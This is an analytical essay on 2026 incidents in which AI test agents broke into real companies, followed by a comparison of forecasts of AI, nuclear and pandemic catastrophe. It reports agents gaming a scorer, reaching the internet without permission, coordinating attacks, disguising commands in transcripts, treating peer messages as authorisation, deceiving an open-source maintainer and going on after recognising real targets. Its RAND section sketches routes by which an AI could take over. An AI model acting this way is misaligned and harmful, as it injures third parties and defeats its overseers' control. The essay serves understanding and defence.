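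Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's production network and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with public models, and it did not know who had attacked it or which model they had used.

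Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. They had been taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards in order to measure what they could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), released on 26 August, gives this sequence:

- 12 May: During training, an agent left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplies software packages.
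- 26 May: An agent gained internet access that OpenAI had not meant to give it.
- 4–8 July: Heavy agent activity knocked out the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which also erased the agents' messages, and restarted its security tests. Agents then set up a new message board.
- 10–12 July: Agents found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. They ran commands on the company's servers and spread through several of its clusters.
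- 13–19 July: Agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster.
- 19–21 July: A security alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests. It connected the activity with Hugging Face on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents on the board were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, all of which it meant to keep isolated from one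 another.

Most of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

The damage was modest for an attack of this size. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later timeline from Hugging Face, which reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets apparently linked to ExploitGym or a similar test, though they also read some records of search queries.

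The outside investigation has limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts, largely with the help of AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact their report, but they wrote that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards was also outside their remit. Their report is therefore good independent evidence about what the agents did that week, but most of what is public about OpenAI's own lapses comes from OpenAI.

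### Looking for a motive

Nobody at OpenAI wanted this incident, so "motive" here can only mean the outcome the agents worked towards in their actions and written reasoning.

Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Hugging Face's engineers inferred instead that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. Within about four hours the agents had found a general way to produce the answers themselves, but they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. Some agents joined the attack for other reasons, such as looking for solutions to particular tasks.

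Both accounts describe proxy gaming, but they imply different risks for other organisations. If the agents wanted only the answers, similar agents pose little threat to companies that hold no test answers. But if they wanted to know how their work would be judged, such agents might break into any organisation that seemed to have relevant information. The METR finding is the more worrying of the two, and it has better evidence behind it.

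The agents spent days attacking another company while trying to defeat a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run, so the attack did not raise their score.

The test pushed the agents toward this behavior. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks, although they could have stopped. Some ended their runs early, at the risk of failing, so that the others could learn how the scorer responded.

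The agents' reasoning also includes objections. Some agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part. Another noted that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. It carried on after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. Some members of human gangs also have doubts, but they generally know that an accomplice cannot authorise a crime.

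### Patches

A company that suffers an ordinary attack can fix its own systems but can do little about the attacker. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. OpenAI had done much the same after the outage in early July. It rebuilt its package server and revoked the agents' credentials, but the agents were back on the internet the day it finished the rebuild.

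OpenAI could also change the attacker, because the attacker was a model it had trained. The company reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the model tried to find hidden files and probe the surrounding system more often as training went on. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and to train them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

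Retraining a model addresses the cause more directly than a patch does, but it is harder to check. An engineer can usually confirm that a particular software flaw is gone, but a model may pass a test and misbehave later, as research on emergent misalignment found. Retraining also makes only one model safer, whereas a patch closes a flaw to every attacker, human or AI.

METR has asked companies to log such incidents and to examine how training and deployment produced the "motives" behind the worst of them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It would prefer that independent researchers take part.

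### Attribution and blame

Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days, but the reconstruction did not reveal who was responsible. The company reported the break-in to the police. Five days passed before OpenAI came forward, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, then said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

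Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compares the incident with the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment by the graduate student Robert Morris that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. A jury convicted Morris even though he said he meant no damage. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction, ruling that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended to enter computers without authorisation.

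The precedent fits OpenAI less well than Schneier suggests, since no employee appears to have intended any access to Hugging Face. A claim of carelessness looks stronger. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI says one team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand how much the agents were communicating.

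Schneier also says that if the agents had come from a Chinese company, it would have been an international crisis. For five days, nothing Hugging Face had published ruled out this possibility. Investigators of ordinary cyber attacks sometimes accuse the wrong government. With a rogue agent, they might correctly identify the country it came from but wrongly conclude that someone there had ordered the attack.

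### The other incidents of 2026

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had broken into the real systems of one of three organisations. The earliest break-in was in April. Irregular, which builds and runs such tests, had supplied the test environment. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

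The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued. It gained access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, but decided that it was in a simulation. It published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems.
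- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic took some encouragement from the fact that its newest model stopped, but acknowledged that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes it to a configuration error, as in Anthropic's case. Willison recounts that Google later confirmed its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, during a test run by Irregular. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes an Irregular test in which OpenAI's models got into a real website with the same name as the test's fictional company.

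According to the *Incident Report* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the institute tested seven models on a security challenge in July, over 122 runs. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI detected the unauthorised actions while they were happening, stopped every run within an hour of the first alert, and found no resulting harm.

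AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no legitimate solution existed. Other agents misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve the task legitimately. Nobody had told the agents to deceive people. AISI could not establish whether or when the agents recognised that their targets were real.

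### Losses that nobody can price yet

To price a policy, an insurer needs to know how often a loss happens and how much it costs. The 2026 disclosures give some frequencies:

- Anthropic's review: 6 of 141,006 runs ≈ 0.004%
- AISI's tests: 10 of 122 runs ≈ 8%

The second rate is nearly 2,000 times the first, and neither describes ordinary use. Anthropic searched a wide range of past tests, whereas AISI studied one difficult challenge with open internet access. The rate also depends on the model. By subtraction, 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs at AISI went wrong (21%), compared with 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%).

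Even these runs were not independent of one another, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website that later agents found and used. Copies of one model may also all misbehave at once, which could make the damage harder to insure than house fires, since those seldom happen together. Insurers already have this problem with self-spreading malware, and rogue agents could make it worse.

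Severity is even harder to estimate, because Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't include the cost of the damage and AISI found no damage. Insurers would also have to decide whether an intrusion that nobody ordered was an attack, an accident or the result of a defective product. A similar dispute followed the NotPetya attack of 2017, which the American and British governments blamed on Russia. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion. Its insurers argued that the attack was an act of war, which the policies excluded, but New Jersey courts ruled for Merck.

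### Five words for the same kind of event

The people who described these incidents chose words that suggest different causes, and therefore different remedies.

| Word | Cause it suggests | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | The barrier was too weak for the agent behind it | Stronger isolation |
| Hack | An attacker got in through a flaw | Patches, and charges against whoever was responsible |
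| Misconfiguration | A person set up the test wrongly | Checks before each test |
| Rogue | The system formed an aim that nobody gave it | Different training, limits on autonomy |
| Evaluation failure | The test provoked the behaviour | Solvable tasks, clear rules, live monitoring |

Several speakers chose words that placed the cause of an incident outside their own product. Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software that surrounds a model and lets it act. The software that OpenAI's agents had used as a base belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, spoke of "the rogue agent", as Willison records, and added that the customer had left the software open to anyone on the internet.

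News outlets mixed the terms "hacked" and "rogue". PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) used "hacked" for Anthropic's models and "rogue" for OpenAI's. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that the agents at AISI had not broken out of their test environment. The headline is compatible with the article because an agent can act against its operators' wishes by using access they left open.

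Fortune (2026) gave the mildest account of the Hugging Face attack, quoting one of the company's employees, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That is probably true, but an intrusion can be serious even when the intruder doesn't mean to damage anything. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI eventually called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security.

The Hugging Face attack fits the narrow sense of "rogue" well, because some agents wrote that they were outside the scope of their task and attacked anyway. "Escape" also fits, since the agents found their own way onto the internet. "Misconfiguration" is a fair description of the cases where Anthropic models mistook real companies for part of the exercise, but it is less fair for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that its target was real.

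### Ordinary failures, or small versions of something worse?

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the Hugging Face attack was a security failure that ordinary practice can fix. OpenAI had deliberately lowered the models' safeguards, and the agents got in through exposed credentials and software flaws, as human attackers do. The Center considered only the agents' autonomy new. It recommends familiar precautions: isolating any system that runs untrusted code, keeping credentials short-lived and giving each account as little access as possible.

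OpenAI's later findings support much of this. The company already monitored the reasoning of many of its models but had not turned that monitoring on for these tests. It calculates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. When the company ran similar tests with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI made these measurements itself, with hindsight.

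The Center also suspected marketing, because a company that admits its model is dangerously capable is advertising that capability. It advised readers to wait for independent corroboration, which Hugging Face's forensic work and the METR investigation have since provided, at least for the attack and the agents' part in it.

It also noted that the strongest models solved only about 10–20% of the tasks in tests such as ExploitGym. By OpenAI's figures, 700 of the 898 tasks, or 78%, had been solved at least once by at least one of its models. The first figure measures what a single model can do, but the second may be more relevant for agents that share their discoveries.

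OpenAI took the more serious view and called the incident a "warning shot". One way to test this view is to compare the attack with what a catastrophic rogue AI would need. In September Axios wrote that AI would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

The agents reached real systems. Together they pursued a plan for several days, though many individual runs ended sooner and the agents often got in one another's way. Their concealment was crude. They had learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7% of transcripts, but every case they saw was a small and obvious trial. The agents avoided oversight until 19 July, mostly because nobody was watching the right place. OpenAI reported no resistance when it began to stop the runs.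 The incident therefore had several of the ingredients in weak form, but not the one that would have made it irreversible.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, suggests how a larger version might happen without any great advance in AI. He replaces the package server with email, chat and shared documents, and the test agents with the personal assistants that people run on their own devices. He says the result has the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine. There is some evidence for this idea, since the test agents had already recruited one another into an attack by leaving messages.

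The two readings lead to nearly the same work now, including isolating test systems and monitoring them, but they differ on whether that work will be enough for more capable models. The security reading better explains the damage of July 2026, because simple, known precautions would have prevented most of it. It is less convincing as a forecast, because it depends on defenders noticing in time. OpenAI failed to notice for eleven days, although it could have stopped the agents on any of them. AISI likewise wrote that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow and had depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

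### The cyber Pearl Harbor that never came

People who warn of computer catastrophes have been wrong before. In 1991 the security writer Winn Schwartau told Congress that an "electronic Pearl Harbor" was waiting to happen. In 2012 the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life. Attackers have since done serious harm, but not on the scale that the name suggests. They cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours in 2015, and the NotPetya malware cost companies around the world an estimated $10 billion.

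In *AI and Cyber*, a 2025 commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, Tom Johansmeyer argues that fears about AI are repeating the history of fears about cyberwar. In 1993, John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, two analysts at the RAND Corporation, announced that cyberwar was coming. Nearly twenty years later, the political scientist Thomas Rid replied that it had never come and probably never would, but the fear persisted despite the evidence. Johansmeyer sees the same pattern in discussions of AI, where writers rely on words such as "could" and "may" because they have little experience to draw on. He worries that governments will treat AI as a military threat too early, adopt deterrence as their strategy and cause needless escalation. He also thinks that talk of extinction distracts security staff from present threats.

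The events of 2026 weaken one part of Johansmeyer's argument, because rogue AI intrusions are no longer hypothetical. AI agents have broken into real companies without orders to do so, and several rival developers, a victim and a government institute have documented it. But Johansmeyer mainly objected to inferring catastrophe from such evidence. That objection still stands, since the history of cyber war would also lead us to expect frequent intrusions with limited damage.

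His point about defence also holds up fairly well. He expected defenders to use AI against AI-driven attacks, and Hugging Face used it to detect and analyse the intrusion. However, safeguards blocked the commercial models it tried first from processing the attack data, because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run.

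The history of cyber war is a weaker guide to rogue AI where human restraint shaped that history. Johansmeyer cites the political scientist Erik Gartzke, who argued that a foreign power would start a cyber war only if it was ready to face American military force. Fear of retaliation may help explain why no government has attempted a cyber Pearl Harbor, but we can't rely on a rogue AI to share that fear.

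Other obstacles would hinder an agent as much as a government. Destroying equipment with code has usually required specialist knowledge of the machines. Stuxnet's developers are thought to have tested the program on real centrifuges before it wrecked about a thousand of Iran's around 2010. None of the agents in the 2026 disclosures damaged machinery, and the systems they entered held mostly data and passwords.

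## How probable is an AI catastrophe beside the others?

No AI catastrophe has ever happened, so every published probability of one is a judgement. Most people who publish a figure estimate the risk from AI alone, which is of little use for comparing AI with nuclear war or a pandemic. A few researchers have estimated several risks together. In most of their estimates, AI is the most likely cause of human extinction this century, but the probability they give for extinction caused by AI varies more than twentyfold.

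### Estimates on one scale

In an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, participants gave superintelligent AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction before 2100, according to the encyclopedia article *Global catastrophic risk*. They also gave 5% to weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, which few people now discuss, but only 2% to an engineered pandemic and 1% to nuclear war. The organisers advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt", partly because people who attend such a conference have their own biases.

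The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six. AI made up most of that, at one in ten, followed by engineered pandemics at one in 30. He put the risk from nuclear war at only one in 1,000 because he thought humanity would probably survive such a war and eventually recover, not because he thought one improbable.

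Ord started from the common expert view that machines had roughly an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century. His one-in-ten estimate for AI therefore implies about a one-in-five chance of existential catastrophe if such machines are built. He warned that any of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if he had overstated the risk from AI and understated the risk from nuclear war by that much, AI would still be about ten times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he said that the risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote the book and that from nuclear war had risen, but he did not publish a new set of figures.

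People often misquote Ord's estimate of one in six. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for example, gives it as the probability of human extinction, although he also counted outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose their prospects. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes such a disaster.) The same paper reports a newer estimate from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. In March 2026, their average forecast was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points.

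### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Ord's figures are one man's opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried to collect better ones between June and October 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a tested record of accuracy on short-run questions, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. They worked through 59 questions in four stages:

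1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and everyone could revise.
3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, who argued and revised again.
4. Each merged team read another team's written arguments before its members settled their final forecasts.

Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). That makes the results more considered than answers to a questionnaire.

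The organisers paid participants for accuracy, but could not wait until 2100 to check their forecasts. For questions beyond 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and earned more for being close. They also gave prizes for persuasive written reasoning. Reciprocal scoring is useful only if people who are good at predicting their colleagues' answers are also good at predicting events. The organisers had some evidence of this for short-range forecasts and none for long-range ones.

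The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, which would now mean about 800 million deaths. It defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. Both thresholds are extreme. The essay *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades, so they might not have counted even as catastrophes.

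The table shows the tournament's median forecasts beside the other estimates. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the AI figures. The nuclear figures come from the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, the engineered pathogen figures from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and the totals from the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

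| Who, and when | Outcome | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pathogens | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1% | 2% | 19% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 0.8% | 9% |
| Experts, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 8% | 3% | 20% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% | 1% |
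| Experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | 1% | 6% |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | about 3% | – | – | 5% |

In the expert rows, each figure for a single risk comes from specialists in that risk. The pathogen column is the weakest. Only seven biologists and biosecurity specialists answered the final survey on pathogens, whereas there were about 30 AI specialists and 13 nuclear specialists. The organisers also kept the worst pathogen questions out of the team discussions, because they feared that participants would think up dangerous ideas and write them down. Williams writes that every group thought pathogens less dangerous than AI or nuclear weapons, but the seven specialists' 1% for extinction is higher than the nuclear specialists' 0.55%.

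### AI and nuclear war change places

For the superforecasters, the more dangerous technology depended on the threshold. They thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing each extinction forecast by the matching catastrophe forecast shows roughly where the difference lies:

- AI: 0.38 ÷ 2.13 ≈ 18%
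- Nuclear war: 0.074 ÷ 4 ≈ 2%
- Engineered pathogens: 0.01 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 1%

The superforecasters' medians imply that nearly one in five AI catastrophes would go on to kill almost everyone, compared with about one in fifty nuclear catastrophes. (These are ratios between medians, so they need not match what any one forecaster believed.) The forecasters' written arguments help to explain the difference. A nuclear war would fall mostly on the northern hemisphere, and people on remote islands or the Arctic tundra would not be targets. Nobody would have much reason to hunt for survivors afterwards, whereas an AI that had deliberately killed 800 million people might keep killing.

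The experts gave AI catastrophe a higher probability than nuclear catastrophe at both thresholds. But each estimate came from specialists in that risk, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the two groups.

Whether forecasters ranked AI or nuclear weapons as the greater danger depended as much on the date as on the death toll, so any comparison should specify both. For the years up to 2030, the superforecasters gave nuclear catastrophe a 0.5% chance and AI catastrophe 0.01%, and they thought nuclear weapons ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction. For the period up to 2050, they thought AI was more likely to cause extinction. The specialists gave nuclear catastrophe a 1% chance and AI catastrophe 0.35% by 2030, but 3.4% and 5% by 2050. In 2022, then, both groups thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause mass death in the rest of the decade.

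The forecasters also did not think that the larger risk should always get the most money. The organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that so far spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. AI received the largest share in nearly every case, even from superforecasters who thought nuclear catastrophe more likely. The exception was the superforecasters' final answer on the $50 billion, which gave the largest share to nuclear risk. Hadshar and the institute suggest that participants thought AI safety was underfunded relative to the size of the problem, which they could believe even if they thought AI the smaller risk.

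### Why few people changed their minds

After four months of paid argument, the two groups were still about as far apart on AI as when they began. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if people weighed evidence as probability theory recommends, since groups that share their evidence should converge. They think it more likely that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result would embarrass them within their lifetimes. As support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the next few years. Those people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

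Participants gave more ordinary explanations. In comments on the institute's announcement, several complained that the discussion was held in written threads among a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames, and that replies could take more than a week. One said that by the time he got feedback, he had forgotten his own reasoning. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

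Recruitment may also have widened the gap. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat. Less worried experts may not have wanted to spend months debating catastrophic risks. The tournament therefore does not show what the typical AI specialist thought in 2022.

In 2023 the institute went on to study the disagreement directly, bringing together 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks on AI alone, so their effort was more focused than in the tournament. At the end the concerned group still put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

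The two groups then worked together to find cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators would discover that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did a little of this, though not the part about avoiding shutdown.

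Although the groups' headline numbers differed, both expected machines to surpass people by the end of the century. They also gave similar odds that AI would do humanity severe harm over the next thousand years, such as a collapse in population or well-being. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about speed and whether people would have time to correct their mistakes. One of the sceptics later wrote that the group broadly regarded even a risk of 0.1% to 1% as frighteningly high.

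### How the early forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's shorter-run questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Across several tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and experts 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. For one question, forecasters predicted when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Two companies' systems did so in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

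This counts against the superforecasters' view of AI, but less than it seems to, because predictions of slow progress can be proved wrong sooner than predictions of fast progress. If AI gains a skill within three years, anyone who thought it was twenty years away is already wrong, but a prediction of a machine takeover by 2040 cannot yet be disproved.

The tournament's closing survey gives some idea of how much the error matters. It asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070, and then to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100:

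| | Original forecast | If general AI arrives by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% |
| AI experts | 2% | 6% |

The original forecasts differ from those in the larger table because fewer people answered this survey. Faster progress would roughly quadruple the superforecasters' estimate of the risk, but it would still be only a sixth of the experts' estimate. The remaining disagreement is over whether a very capable AI would kill everyone, and scores on mathematics problems have almost no bearing on that.

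A different hint about accuracy favours the sceptics, because the participants who were best at reciprocal scoring tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, against 3% for AI experts as a whole. But that top fifth was five people. Superforecasters also had an advantage at reciprocal scoring because they were good at predicting one another, and many of them already knew each other's views.

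More questions resolve in 2030, including some about disease and the use of nuclear weapons. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute hopes the results will show whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about extinction. Even a clear answer wouldn't establish whose views on extinction are accurate, because someone can be good at predicting ordinary events and bad at predicting unprecedented ones. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had noted in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback arrives slowly and that nobody is sure which short-run events are good proxies for the long run.

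### Newer surveys

In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers so far, with responses from 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% put the chance at 10% or more, and describes a "broad consensus" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. That is a strong reading, since 62% put the chance below 10%.

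The survey also shows that such estimates are unreliable, because they change with the wording of the question. Respondents asked about any way in which AI might cause extinction or permanent disempowerment gave a median of 5%, while a different group asked only about a failure to control AI gave 10%, even though the narrower outcome cannot be more probable than the broader one. The words "inability to control" apparently made the danger easier to imagine. The tournament's organisers found a far larger effect in a parallel survey of the public, where asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of a percentage lowered the typical estimate of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. Experts are probably less suggestible, but nobody has measured by how much.

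Individual researchers' estimates vary widely. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun puts it near zero. Bengio said 20% in 2023. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10% to 25%.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of 111 AI experts on the reasons for this spread. Many did not know the basic ideas of AI safety, and only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to systems with very different goals. The experts who knew least about such ideas were also the least worried. One possible reason is that the arguments persuade people who study them. Another is that people who are already worried are more likely to read them.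 A single survey cannot establish which explanation is right.

The newest expert panel forecasts the speed of AI progress more than its danger. *Introducing LEAP* describes this standing panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute questions repeatedly. It reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI does years of research in days, and a 28% chance of slow progress, though one reader disputed that summary of the answers.

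Open Nuclear Network (2024), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked specialists in nuclear weapons how likely it is that a nuclear event will kill at least 10 million people by 2045, the centenary of Hiroshima. Pax Sapiens' *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* gives their estimate as 5%, well above the superforecasters'. This estimate can't be compared directly with the AI researchers' 5%, which has no date attached and is for something like the end of humanity, whereas the nuclear event could kill as few as one person in 800.

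### RAND's three routes to extinction

Scenario analysts ask how a disaster could happen instead of how likely it is. In May 2025 Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute that helped shape nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove this in three ways.

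To use nuclear weapons, an AI would have to gain control of launch systems or deceive leaders into ordering a strike. The team concluded that even if every warhead exploded, the blasts, fallout and dimmed sunlight would probably leave some people alive. The AI would need another way to kill the survivors.

**Pathogens.** An AI would have to design a disease, have it manufactured and release it widely before anyone responded. Extreme lethality would still not be enough:

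8 billion people × 0.01% who survive = 800,000 survivors

That is 160 times the tournament's threshold for extinction. The AI would therefore need several pathogens at once, or a way to reach isolated communities and people who had sealed themselves off. The team could not rule this out.

**Geoengineering.** Some industrial gases trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. An AI that had factories make enough of them could make the whole planet too hot for people to live on. It would have to control a large chemical industry and hide the production for years. The team could not rule this out either.

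To cause extinction by any of the three routes, an AI must have that aim, control the physical systems that do the killing, persuade or deceive people into helping while it hides its plan, and keep running after the people who maintain its power stations are dead. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, Vermeer considers pandemics a more serious extinction threat than nuclear war or climate change. He opposes shutting down AI research but wants more work on safety.

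The team did not prove its hypothesis. Only a conclusive scenario could have refuted it, and almost no scenario about a future technology can be conclusive. The study does establish that killing everyone is much harder than killing very many people. The superforecasters had reached the same view about nuclear war and pathogens, but were less sure of it for AI.

It is less certain that an AI would need to kill people deliberately. Some of the tournament's forecasters argued that it might kill them as a side effect, by using up resources they need or by cooling the Earth to suit its machines. Such an AI would not have to hunt for survivors, because there would be nowhere left for people to survive.

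### If an AI could take its time

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaign group, replied to the RAND study in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argues that the RAND team pictured an AI that must kill everyone before people can stop it. The study is reassuring largely because this would take time, during which survivors could notice, organise and switch the system off. They could do none of this if people had already lost control for good. The AI could order part of the population to kill the rest, or have a few people build weapons under a false pretext. The group says there would be "no hurry", since the AI would have billions of years.

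The reply deals well with the practical obstacles. Remote islanders are safe from a pandemic that ends in two years, but not from a ruler with unlimited time. The reply also notes that past genocides needed little technology once the killers controlled the territory.

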